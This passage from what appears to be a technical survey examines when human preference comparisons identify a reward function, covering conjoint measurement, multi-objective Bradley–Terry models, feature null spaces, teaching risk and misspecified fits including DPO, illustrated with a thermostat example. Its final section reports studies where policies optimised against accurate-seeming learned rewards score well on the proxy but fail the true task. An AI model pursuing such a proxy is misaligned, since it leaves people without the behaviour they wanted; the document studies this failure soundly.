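
- People can rank any two distributions.
- Their rankings are transitive.
- Mixing both distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.
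- If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These properties hold if and only if some reward function ranks the distributions by expected total reward. The total reward of each trajectory is then unique up to an added constant and a positive factor. The reward may depend on the whole history, so the theorem allows returns of any shape but does not guarantee that a reward on single states exists.

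People's preferences may violate these conditions. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider someone who ranks every distribution with any chance of a particular disaster, even a tiny one, below every distribution without it. No expected reward reproduces this ranking, because no chance of the disaster is small enough to be acceptable. An optimal policy still exists, but a learner that fitted a reward to such choices would have the wrong kind of objective, however many gambles it queried.

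### Values that add

The third source of a scale is choices between pairs of outcomes, which require neither gambles nor mistakes. Suppose the agent plays two episodes, and the person values the pair by the sum of the two rewards. The person chooses between one win and one loss, worth r_win − 10 together, and two safe results, worth 0. They pick the safe results if r_win is 9 and the win with the loss if it is 11, so a single noiseless choice distinguishes the two cases. For the broken thermostat, asking whether two cold hours are better than one comfortable hour and one hot hour reveals whether c is above ½.

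The theory behind this is additive conjoint measurement, which *Unique finite conjoint measurement* credits to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964. It concerns options with several components, x = (x₁, …, x_n), and asks when there are functions v₁, …, v_n such that people prefer the option with the larger sum v₁(x₁) + … + v_n(x_n). Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a general version. Let each component range over a connected set, such as an interval of numbers, and let at least three components matter to the person. Then continuous functions of this kind exist if and only if the preferences have these properties:

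- The person can rank all options, and the ranking is transitive.
- The ranking is continuous, so that it has no sudden jumps.
- Whether one option beats another never depends on a component that has the same value in both.

If only two components matter, the theorem needs one more property, the Thomsen condition. Write (a, t) for an option with a in its first component and t in its second. If (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) must be as good as (c, s). Any utility that is a sum of one value for each component satisfies this, because the terms for b and t cancel when the two equalities are added.

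The functions are almost unique. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that, for single components, any other functions that work have the form a·v_i + b_i, where the positive factor a is the same for all components and the constant b_i can differ for each. Any increasing transformation F of the total would preserve the order, but F(v₁ + v₂) is again a sum of separate functions only if F is a straight line. Requiring additivity therefore excludes all the nonlinear transformations that an order alone allows.

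The functions v_i may have any continuous shape, including one with a peak in the middle. For example, suppose the thermostat reading varies continuously from 0 to 2, and the true comfort curve is 2x − x² in both the morning and the afternoon. We use the morning change from 0 to 0.1 as the unit of comfort. Starting from an afternoon reading of 0, we find the reading t₁ for which the occupant is indifferent between (0.1, 0) and (0, t₁). We then find t₂ for which (0.1, t₁) is as good as (0, t₂), and so on, so each afternoon step is worth exactly one morning unit. The first three readings are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.34. The widening gaps show that comfort flattens as it approaches its peak, and we can learn this without the occupant making mistakes or considering gambles.

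This construction needs a component that can vary finely enough to produce exact indifference, but not every component has to. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that two are enough if those two have an additive representation of their own and the preferences over all components are independent in the sense above.

With only wins, losses and safe results, comparing bundles gives bounds on r_win, not an exact value. Distinguishing an r_win of 9 from one of 9.5 takes a choice between a bundle of 11 wins and 10 losses and a bundle of 21 safe results, because 11 · 9 is less than 100 and 11 · 9.5 is more. Narens (1974) proves that certain infinite structures with unique scales are limits of finite structures, whose scales become closer to unique as elements are added.

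The method's weak point is its assumption that values add. An occupant who dislikes changes in temperature will judge a warm afternoon differently after a cold morning, and no sum of separate functions can represent that. Even when values add across outcomes that are certain, the resulting scale may not describe how the person treats risk. Someone could prefer one win and one loss to two safe results, which implies an r_win above 10, and still refuse a single gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. The designer then has to decide whether the policy should maximise the expected sum of rewards, as usual, or follow the person's attitude to gambles.

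### Noise of unknown shape

Econometricians have studied a closely related problem, in which people choose between two options with noise of unknown distribution. Charles Manski proved in 1985 that a weighted sum of features can be identified up to a positive factor. The noise only needs a median of zero for every pair of options, so that people choose the better option at least half the time. Its spread and shape may differ between pairs. In effect, the majority choice can be treated as a noiseless choice, and the linear model already assumes additivity.

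Manski also needed the feature differences to vary enough. They must not all satisfy one linear equation, and at least one feature with a nonzero weight must be able to take any real value, whatever the other features are. For example, suppose people choose between a win and a safe result plus m points, where points add directly to the reward. As m rises, the majority switches from the win to the safe result at m = r_win, so varying m measures r_win. If m could only be 5 or 15, the choices would not distinguish r_win = 9 from r_win = 11.

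In 1992, Rosa Matzkin replaced the weighted sum with an unknown function of the features. She assumed that the noise is independent of the features but also left its distribution unspecified. An opposite change in the noise distribution can then cancel an increasing transformation of the function, so she restricted attention to classes of functions in which no member is an increasing transformation of another. Her result also requires continuity and enough variation in the features.

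One such class contains functions whose value doubles whenever every feature doubles. This suits some production problems but not comfort, which falls when a comfortable temperature doubles. In another class, one feature enters additively with a known weight. If the occupant's reward is g(x) minus the price of heating, with g unknown, then the price difference at which choices split evenly between two readings equals the difference in g. This works wherever g peaks, but it requires someone to vary the price and the occupant to treat the price as a plain subtraction from reward.

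### Comfort, cost and the split between them

Many rewards combine several objectives, and designers may want to know each one separately. Write the reward as w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ is comfort and r₂ is the negative of the heating cost. Doubling r₁ and halving w₁ leaves the total unchanged, so choices based on the total cannot separate a weight from the scale of its component. "Comfort has weight 3" has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of comfort. The choices can still determine the trade-off, which is how much heating cost a given improvement in comfort is worth.

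Determining even that much requires components that vary separately. If comfort and cost both depend only on the temperature, any function of temperature can move from one to the other. Here are two ways of splitting the same total reward:

| Reading | Total | Comfort, cost (split 1) | Comfort, cost (split 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 3, −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |

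The split is irrelevant to finding the best policy under the total reward, but it matters if the designer wants to change the balance later. If the price of heating doubles, nothing changes under split 1 and x = 1 remains best. Under split 2, the totals become 0, −1 and −4, and the best policy is to leave the room cold.

Asking a different question can reveal the split. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) attaches a vector of objective weights to every comparison, and the person states which segment is better under those weights. If the occupant judges by comfort alone, split 1 implies a preference for x = 1 over x = 2, and split 2 implies the reverse. The stated weights also fix the relative scale of the components. These questions are harder to answer than ordinary comparisons because people have to set aside their own priorities and apply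 the given ones.

### When people may answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues instead omit the weights from the question and allow four answers. A person can prefer the first trajectory, prefer the second, find them equally good, or call them incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer.

In their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, each trajectory has d values, one per objective. Let δ be the vector of differences between the two trajectories, S the sum of its entries, and D the length of the vector that remains after subtracting the average entry from each. D is zero when both trajectories differ by the same amount on every objective, and it grows as the objectives pull apart. The four answers receive these scores:

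- prefer the first: S/2
- prefer the second: −S/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γD + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. The parameter γ measures sensitivity to conflict, while α and β set how readily the person uses the last two answers. With one objective and only the first two answers available, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

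Suppose there are two objectives, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first trajectory is better by 2 on both, the person prefers it with probability 0.73. If it is better by 2 on one and worse by 2 on the other, the person calls the pair incomparable with probability 0.82. Drago and colleagues note that discarding such answers is common practice, but doing so would lose the information about where the objectives conflict.

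They assume that each objective is a weighted sum of k known features. The comparisons must include enough distinct feature differences to determine a quadratic function of them, which takes at least k(k + 1)/2, and must show some difference at two magnitudes. Unlimited answers then identify the sum of the objectives for every trajectory. They identify how the objectives differ from their average only up to scale, because doubling these deviations and halving γ leaves every probability unchanged.

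The remaining uncertainty depends on the number of objectives. With one objective, nothing remains uncertain. With two, the only remaining ambiguity is which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well, because the answers depend on the deviations only through their length, and rotating the deviations doesn't change their length. For example, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) both have a sum of 3 and the same D, so the model assigns them the same four probabilities, even though the first trajectory is at least as good on every objective in the first case and worse on one in the second.

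This matters for Pareto-optimal policies, those for which no other policy is better on some objective and at least as good on the rest. Designers often search for them by maximising different weighted averages of the objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that the policies that are best under equal weights are always recovered. For other weights, the guarantee depends on d and on whether the assumed value of γ is correct. They recommend assuming a value at least as large as the true one.

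With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighted average of the learned objectives is also best for some weighted average of the true ones. The learner may still miss other policies that are best for a weighted average of the true objectives. If the assumed γ is twice the true value, even a weight of 1 on one learned objective corresponds to true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the learner never finds policies that are best only at more extreme weights.

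With three objectives, a policy found with weights less than about 0.41 in Euclidean distance from equal weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is Pareto-optimal. With weights farther from equal, another policy may beat the recovered one on all three objectives. The theorem limits how much better that policy can be. Even when all the weight is on one objective, no policy can beat the recovered one on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range that any objective spans.

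With more than three objectives, the region of safe weights shrinks, and Drago and colleagues have no comparable bound outside it. They conjecture that four possible answers can identify only a limited number of objectives. Their results also assume that people answer "incomparable" because objectives conflict. A person may give the same answer because the question was unclear or the trajectories showed too little, and that answer would still count as conflict in the model.

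## Why a linear model on fixed features cannot separate some policies

Suppose again that the occupant chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, and that people can compare any two trajectories as often as they like. Restricting the reward model to a weighted sum of fixed features can by itself make it impossible to find the best policy.

### Equal feature expectations force a tie

Under a linear reward model, a policy π has expected return w·μ(π). If two policies π₁ and π₂ have the same feature expectations μ, then

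w·μ(π₁) − w·μ(π₂) = w·( μ(π₁) − μ(π₂) ) = w·0 = 0

for every weight vector w. The model therefore gives the two policies the same expected return, however much data it is fitted to and whatever method does the fitting.

A linear model cannot separate policies A and B when temperature x is the only feature, because both policies have a mean temperature of 1. Any weight w gives both an expected return of w, although their true returns are 1 and 0. Adding a constant feature, which is 1 at every reading, doesn't help because it changes both expected returns by the same amount.

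In comparisons of single hours, the linear model can perfectly fit either comfortable against cold or comfortable against hot, but not both. The log-odds of comfortable against cold are 1, which requires a weight of 1 on x. The log-odds of comfortable against hot are also 1, which requires a weight of −1.

A single comparison of two-hour trajectories can show the conflict. Let (0, 2) be a cold hour followed by a hot one, and let (1, 1) be two comfortable hours. Without discounting, their true returns are 0 and 2, so the occupant prefers (1, 1) with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881. Both trajectories have a feature sum of 2, so the linear model gives them equal returns and must predict σ(0) = 0.5.

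After 10,000 repetitions, about 8,810 choices will favour (1, 1), and the model will still predict 5,000. The log-odds calculation would recover the difference of 2 from these choices, but no weight on x can represent that difference. Replacing the logistic function with another function of the difference in return would not help, since the model always computes a difference of zero.

### The same fact in imitation learning

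Research on imitation learning uses this identity to justify looking for a policy with the same feature expectations as an observed expert. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the true reward is linear in the features, a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly also earns the expert's return, even when the true weights are unknown.

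*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows that if two policies' vectors of feature expectations are at most ε apart, their returns differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less.

Osa and colleagues point out that several policies can have the same expected feature counts, so imitation methods need another criterion to choose among them. A common one is maximum entropy, which selects the most random behaviour that matches the counts. This choice doesn't affect the return if the true reward is linear in the features, but it can greatly reduce it if the reward is nonlinear. A learner that observes policy A and matches only the mean temperature could end up with policy B, which makes the room cold half the time and hot the other half.

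### The null space of the features

To find all such ties, write the occupancy of a policy as a vector η(π) with one entry per state, and put the feature vectors into a matrix M with one column per state. The feature expectations are then μ(π) = M η(π). For the thermostat with features 1 and x,

M = [ 1 1 1 ; 0 1 2 ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Policy A has occupancy (0, 1, 0) and policy B has (½, 0, ½), so their difference is d = (−½, 1, −½). Multiplying by M gives

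M d = ( −½ + 1 − ½, 1 − 1 ) = (0, 0).

The null space of M, the set of all vectors that M maps to zero, here consists of the multiples of (−1, 2, −1). Two policies are inseparable, meaning they tie under every weight vector, exactly when the difference d between their occupancies lies in this null space. If the true rewards are R = (0, 1, 0), the true difference in return between A and B is R·d = 1.

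If rewards can depend on actions, M has one column for each state-action pair, so its null space is usually large. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimension of the space that contains all occupancies as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 reachable states and 4 actions, policies can differ in 300 independent directions. A model with 20 features leaves at least 280 of them in its null space.

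Many of these ties may be harmless, because policies the model cannot separate can also have equal true returns. The harm depends on how much the true reward varies along the null space.

### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a measure of this. It studies a teacher who demonstrates behaviour to a learner with different features. For example, a human driver may think in high-level terms, while an autonomous car has only distance sensors and cameras. The true reward is a weighted sum of the teacher's features, and the learner observes a linear transformation of them, such as a subset.

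This framework can represent a reward that peaks in the middle, although both parties assume linear rewards. Suppose the teacher has one indicator feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Any reward on finitely many states is then a weighted sum of the indicators, where each weight is the reward in that state. The teacher's feature expectations are the occupancies, and the learner's transformation is the matrix M. The comfort reward has the weights (0, 1, 0), and a learner that knows only the features 1 and x fits the framework exactly.

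The teaching risk is

ρ = max R·v, over all v with M v = 0 and |v| ≤ 1,

where |v| is the length of v and R is scaled to length 1. Equivalently, ρ is the length of the part of R that lies in the null space. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the whole reward, and 1 if they can express none of it. The definition mentions no demonstrations, so it applies equally to a model fitted to preferences.

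In the thermostat example, the only unit vectors in the null space are (−1, 2, −1)/√6 and its negative. The teaching risk is therefore 2/√6 ≈ 0.816. Splitting the reward into its two parts gives

(0, 1, 0) = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) + (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓).

The first part is constant and is all that the features can represent. The second part lies in the null space and has length 0.816. A linear model can therefore represent the average comfort over the three readings, but not which readings are more comfortable than others.

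If two policies have the same feature expectations in the learner's features, it follows directly from the definition that their true returns differ by at most

ρ · |η(π₁) − η(π₂)|.

The occupancy difference between A and B has length √(¼ + 1 + ¼) ≈ 1.225. Multiplying this length by 0.816 gives 1, the true difference in return. The bound is exact here because the null space is one-dimensional and A and B differ along it.

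Teaching risk can overstate the danger. Removing the constant feature, which leaves only x, raises the risk to 0.894 and the bound to 1.095, even though the constant feature doesn't help distinguish any policies. The null space now includes vectors whose entries do not sum to zero, but no two policies can differ by such a vector because every policy spends exactly one hour in the room.

### A corridor with one visible cell

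Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The rewards of the cells, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner has a single feature, which indicates whether the agent is in the middle cell.

The optimal policy moves to the right end as quickly as possible and then alternates between cells 5 and 4. Its mirror image moves to the left end and alternates between cells 1 and 2. The two policies visit the middle cell equally often, so the learner cannot separate them. The following table compares them with two policies that stay near the middle, using the listed rewards and a discount factor of 0.9.

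| Policy | Discounted visits to the middle | True expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, alternate between 5 and 4 | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| Go left, alternate between 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −6.2 |
| Go to the middle, alternate between 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.1 |
| Go to the middle, alternate between 3 and 2 | 4.65 | −2.1 |

In this corridor, the learner can earn as little as −6.2 if the teacher demonstrates the optimal policy, but will earn at least −2.1 if the teacher demonstrates the third policy. A cautious teacher should therefore demonstrate a policy that is not optimal. These worst cases assume that the learner ends up with a deterministic policy.

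The teaching risk is 1, its maximum, because the learner's only feature marks a cell with zero reward. A learner that optimised a fitted reward would do no better. If it gave the middle cell a positive weight, both policies that stay near the middle would be optimal in its model, even though one earns 2.1 and the other earns −2.1.

### When the features match only approximately

Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues extends the bound to a learner whose feature expectations are within ε of the teacher's. The difference between their true returns is then less than

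ε/σ(M) + ρ · D,

where D is the largest distance between the occupancies of any two policies. The number σ(M) is the smallest factor by which M stretches a vector perpendicular to the null space.

To prove this, we split the occupancy difference into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it. The part in the null space has length at most D, so it changes the true return by at most ρD. The perpendicular part has length less than ε/σ(M), because otherwise M would stretch it to length ε or more. Since R has length 1, this part changes the return by less than ε/σ(M).

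For the thermostat with actions A and B, the bound is ε/0.92 + 1. True returns lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem rules out nothing, even when the learner matches its features perfectly.

In experiments by Haug and colleagues, the bound was often too pessimistic. They used a 20-by-20 grid with 100 indicator features, one for each block of four cells. They gave learners random matrices with between 1 and 100 rows, and had each learner match the feature expectations of an optimal policy. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but it was often high even when the risk was fairly large. High risk did less harm when there was little discounting. They explain that a learner can then do well by knowing where some rewarding state is, even a distant one.

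The theorem also assumes that the learner's main aim is to match the teacher. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) considers learners with their own preferences and finds that they can choose suboptimal policies even when they know the optimal policy's feature expectations. A learner trained on comparisons is further from the theorem's setting because it has no teacher's policy to match. For such a learner, the useful result is the bound on ties, which limits how much the learner can lose by choosing the wrong policy when several with equal feature expectations are tied for best under the fitted reward.

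### The exact condition for harmless ties

A teaching risk of zero guarantees that all ties are harmless, but it asks for more than is necessary. Only differences between the occupancies of actual policies matter. Call these the attainable differences. The exact condition is as follows:

All pairs of inseparable policies have equal true returns if and only if there are weights w such that R·d = w·(M d) for every attainable difference d.

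The true reward must lie in the span of the features on attainable differences, meaning that some weights w satisfy R·d = w·(M d) for every attainable difference d. If such weights exist, inseparable policies have equal returns, because M d = 0 implies R·d = 0.

The converse relies on the shape of the set of occupancies. Karwowski and colleagues state that this set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, made up of all weighted averages of the occupancies of deterministic policies. Any combination of attainable differences is therefore also attainable if we shrink it enough. If inseparable policies always have equal returns, then R·d = 0 for every combination d with M d = 0. Because R·d is linear in d, it then depends on d only through M d, so it has the form w·(M d).

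So either some weights reproduce every difference in true return exactly, or two policies with different true returns tie under all weights. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that two rewards rank all policies alike only if they agree on attainable differences up to a positive factor, so a linear model can rank all policies correctly only in the first case.

The old heater, which cannot warm the room beyond x = 1, shows why the condition refers to attainable differences. Its policies differ only in how they divide the hour between cold and comfortable, so every attainable difference is a multiple of (−1, 1, 0). The true reward and the reward r = x both increase by 1 along this vector, so the linear model can rank every policy correctly, even though comfort still peaks at the middle temperature and the teaching risk is still 0.816.

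*The Feedback-Operator Theorem* (Saravanan, 2026) gives a more general condition of the same kind. Each policy has a vector of consequences, and a feedback operator maps the difference between two policies' vectors to what the learner observes. The theorem shows that feedback identifies the order of policies by welfare if and only if the observed difference always determines which policy is better, or that neither is.

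If consequences are occupancies, the operator is M and welfare is the true return, this reduces to the span condition. Suppose the occupancies of two policies differ by d, and M d = 0. The learner then observes a tie, just as it would if it compared a policy with itself. It can identify the true order only if the true returns are also tied, so that R·d = 0.

Saravanan's theorem also covers orders that no single reward can represent. One policy might count as better than another only if it satisfies several linear criteria at once, such as more comfort and lower cost. Under suitable conditions on the set of differences, the order is identifiable exactly when the feedback reveals every criterion needed to separate better from worse. If the feedback contains Gaussian noise, each criterion has its own noise level, and the noisiest one determines how hard the order is to identify.

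The algebra is the same in Saravanan's setting and the thermostat example, but the remedies are different. In Saravanan's setting, the feedback does not show the difference between the policies, so better feedback would solve the problem. The comparisons in the thermostat example already show the difference, but the linear model cannot represent it without different features.

### When the best policy survives

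Finding the optimal policy requires less than ranking all policies. Suppose the occupant likes heat, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 at readings x = 0, 1 and 2, and each of the thermostat's three actions holds the room at one reading. These rewards are not linear in temperature, since the second increase in temperature adds twice as much reward as the first. But the linear reward r = x has the same optimal policy, which is to hold the room at x = 2.

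The linear model still ranks some policies incorrectly. A policy that holds either x = 0 or x = 2, with equal probability, has a true expected return of 1.5, while holding x = 1 has a return of 1. The two policies tie in the model because they have the same feature expectations. Neither is optimal, so the tie does not affect the choice of the best policy.

This conclusion depends on which actions are available. With the same rewards but only actions A and B, the true returns are 1 and 1.5, and the model cannot identify B as better. The teaching risk is 0.129 in both cases.

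This example appears to contradict Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues. According to that proposition, if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward that is linear in the learner's features. (Rewards that make all policies equal are an exception.) Here the risk is 0.129, but the optimal policy is also optimal under r = x.

This follows from an assumption, which Haug and colleagues describe as technical, that the possible feature expectations form a region with an interior and a smooth boundary. The boundary therefore has a single tangent plane at the optimum, perpendicular to R. If the risk is positive, some direction in the null space is not in this plane, so moving along it leads from the optimum into the interior. The learner cannot distinguish the optimum from the interior point reached this way. An interior point is never best under a linear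 reward that distinguishes any policies, so the optimum cannot be best under such a reward either.

The set of feature expectations is never smooth in this sense when there are finitely many states and actions and at least two features. Karwowski and colleagues show that it is then a polytope, so it either has corners or is too flat to have an interior. With one indicator feature per state, it is always flat because the total occupancy is the same for every policy. Haug and colleagues define their problem with finite sets of states and actions, so the smoothness assumption fails in their setting.

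*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the set of occupancies are exactly the deterministic policies. Each corner is the only optimum for some reward, and it remains the only optimum if that reward changes slightly, because every other corner is worse by some margin. A linear model can therefore single out a deterministic policy if it can represent at least one reward within this range.

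In the example, holding x = 2 has occupancy (0, 0, 1). Adding any nonzero multiple of (−1, 2, −1) makes one of the entries negative, so a linear model can separate this policy from every other. For the original comfort reward, the best occupancy is (0, 1, 0). Moving from it in the direction (1, −2, 1) gives policies that are sometimes cold and sometimes hot but have the same feature expectations as the best policy.

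More generally, a linear reward can make a policy the only optimum if and only if the policy's feature expectations are a corner of the set of all feature expectations and no policy with a different occupancy has the same ones. The policy that holds x = 1 is not at a corner because its mean temperature is halfway between those of the other two policies.

### How much a wrong optimum costs

A very small change in the reward can determine whether the linear model can find the best policy. Let the rewards be 0, 1 and c, with all three readings available. If c is 1.01, x = 2 is best and the linear model can find it. If c is 0.99, x = 1 is best and no linear reward can single it out. The teaching risk rises only from 0.28 to 0.29, and a model that still chose x = 2 would lose only 0.01 in reward.

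The loss in return can be small even where Proposition 1 applies. Suppose the feature expectations fill a disc of radius 1 and the learner sees only the horizontal coordinate. It can then single out only the leftmost and rightmost points, much as in the diagram Haug and colleagues use for their proof. If the true reward points at an angle θ above the horizontal, the teaching risk is sin θ. The best point has a return of 1 and the rightmost point has a return of cos θ, so choosing the rightmost point loses 1 − cos θ. This loss is 0.008 for a teaching risk of 0.129 and 0.42 for a risk of 0.816.

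A model can have large errors and still identify the best action. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) analyses learners that observe numerical rewards. In one example, two actions have true rewards of 20 and 18, but the model assumes that the first is always worth three times the second. The model's best approximation is wrong by 8.5 for each action, much more than the true difference of 2. Least squares gives a positive weight regardless of how often the learner tries each action, and any positive weight correctly ranks the first action higher.

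Banerjee and Gopalan also characterise when this works for every mix of observations. In a model with d weights, each set of d actions with linearly independent features determines the weights that fit those actions' rewards exactly. The learner always chooses the best action if and only if that action has the highest predicted reward under every such set of weights.

For the thermostat, we can fit a line through each pair of readings at x = 0, 1 and 2. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the slopes are 1, 2 and 1.5, so every line is highest at x = 2. With rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the slopes are 1, −1 and 0, so no line is highest at x = 1 alone. The theorem applies to least squares on observed rewards, so it does not determine which weights a fit to preferences would produce.

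Theorem 2 of Haug and colleagues offers a guarantee when the teaching risk is small. It states that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under some reward that is linear in the learner's features. Its shortfall under that reward is at most

D · ‖M‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. Their proof of this theorem never uses smoothness, so it also holds for polytopes. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the bound is 0.49, about a quarter of the range of returns under the reward in question. The actual shortfall is zero.

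The guarantee does not hold in reverse, since a policy that is optimal under that linear reward may still be poor under the true one. For the comfort reward of 0, 1 and 0, the linear reward constructed in the proof is constant, so policies A and B are both optimal under it.

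## What a linear model learns from preferences it cannot represent

The null-space argument shows which policies tie under every linear reward, but not which policy a learner will end up with. Fitting a model always produces weights, even if no weights are right. Those weights usually determine a single policy, which can depend on the pairs people happened to compare.

Suppose the thermostat can hold any of the three readings, temperature x is the only feature, and the occupant chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.

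### The closest wrong model

Let pair i make up a share s_i of all comparisons. Let p_i be the true probability that the occupant picks the first trajectory in the pair, and q_i(w) the probability under the model with weights w. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the weights that maximise

Σ s_i [ p_i ln q_i(w) + (1 − p_i) ln(1 − q_i(w)) ].

This sum would be largest if every q_i(w) equalled p_i. The amount by which it falls short of that ideal is

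Σ s_i KL(p_i, q_i(w)), where KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Maximising the likelihood means minimising the average divergence. Halbert White showed in 1982 that, under general conditions, maximum likelihood estimates of a wrong model converge to the parameters that minimise this average.

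If the true reward is realizable, the true weights bring every term to zero, so the shares s_i don't affect the answer as long as the comparisons determine the weights. If it isn't realizable, some terms must stay positive, and the shares determine which errors count the most.

Suppose the occupant compares a comfortable hour with either a cold or a hot one. The two hours always differ by one unit of temperature, so the model has only one probability to fit, the probability σ(w) of choosing the warmer hour. The best fit sets it equal to the overall fraction of choices that go to the warmer hour. If 80% of the comparisons involve cold and 20% involve hot, this fraction is

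0.8 · 0.731 + 0.2 · 0.269 ≈ 0.639,

which gives w = ln(0.639/0.361) ≈ 0.57. The weight is positive, so the best policy in the model is to keep the room hot.

| Comparisons with cold | Comparisons with hot | Fitted weight | Best policy in the model | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | hold x = 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.57 | hold x = 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | all policies tie | 0 to 1 |
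| 20% | 80% | −0.57 | hold x = 0 | 0 |

The occupant has the same preferences in every row. Even the tie at 50% is of little use, because in a finite sample the fitted weight will almost always be slightly above or below zero. Sampling noise then determines whether the chosen policy keeps the room hot or cold.

Adding comparisons between cold and hot rooms doesn't help either. If they make up half of all comparisons and the rest split 80/20 as before, the weight falls to about 0.11, but any positive weight still selects the hot room.

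### What the fit gets right

At the best weights, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero. Since the derivative of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), this condition works out as

Σ s_i ( p_i − q_i(w) ) ΔΦ_i = 0,

where ΔΦ_i is the difference between the feature totals of the two trajectories. Statisticians call this the score equation. In the 80/20 case it reads

0.8 · (0.731 − 0.639) · 1 + 0.2 · (0.731 − 0.361) · (−1) ≈ 0.

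The model's error is small on the common pair and large on the rare one, and the two errors cancel when each is weighted by how often its pair appears.

The score equation also implies that the chosen trajectories have the same average features in the model as in the data. This is the preference counterpart of matching an expert's feature expectations. Here the average temperature of a chosen hour is 0.84 in both. Because these averages always match, a designer cannot detect a wrong model by comparing them.

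Accuracy is not much better as a check. In the 80/20 case, the model agrees with the occupant's majority choice on every comparison with cold and on none with hot, so it agrees on 80% of comparisons, but its policy earns the minimum possible reward. With shares of 99% and 1%, agreement rises to 99%, and the policy still overheats the room. The model then predicts 72.6% of individual choices correctly, while predictions from the true reward would be correct only 73.1% of the time.

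### Reversals in other models

The same thing can happen when the set of policies is restricted instead of the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. Each policy the language model can express corresponds to an implicit reward, so limiting the policies also limits the rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO with unlimited data finds the implicit reward with the smallest total divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

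In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, and near the starting policy its implicit rewards are all multiples of (1, −1, 0). If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fitted multiple is positive. The trained policy then favours the first response over the second, the best one, and has a lower average reward than the uniform policy it started from. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, the multiple would be about −½ and the policy would favour the second response.

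A wrong choice rule can cause a reversal even if the reward model has no restrictions at all. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that people notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds of a choice are then the difference in reward multiplied by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair. Suppose items A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds, for some small ε, are as follows:

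| Pair | Log-odds in the data | Log-odds in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | ε | −⅔ε |
| B over C | 5ε | 3⅓ε |
| A over C | ε | 2⅔ε |

Most people choose the better item in every pair. But if each item has a single score, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. That sum is 6ε, while the log-odds of A over C in the data are only ε. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fit spreads this 5ε mismatch evenly over the three pairs, which is enough to rank B above A.

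Xing proves that when all log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares projection of the observed log-odds onto the log-odds that some set of scores can produce, with each pair again weighted by its sampling share. By the same formula, comparing A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs would restore the correct order.

The thermostat's log-odds are consistent in this sense, so some reward fits them perfectly and a better feature would fix the problem. No reward fits the log-odds for Xing's three items, so adding features cannot help.

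### Accurate reward models, poor policies

In experiments, reward models that predict preferences well have often produced bad policies. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), an early systematic study, used simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch. The study generated preferences from a known true reward, trained a small neural network as the reward model on 52,326 pairs, and then optimised policies against it. The table compares these policies with ones trained on the true reward.

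| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | True return (learned reward / true reward) | Success rate (learned reward / true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so weak optimisation doesn't explain the failures.

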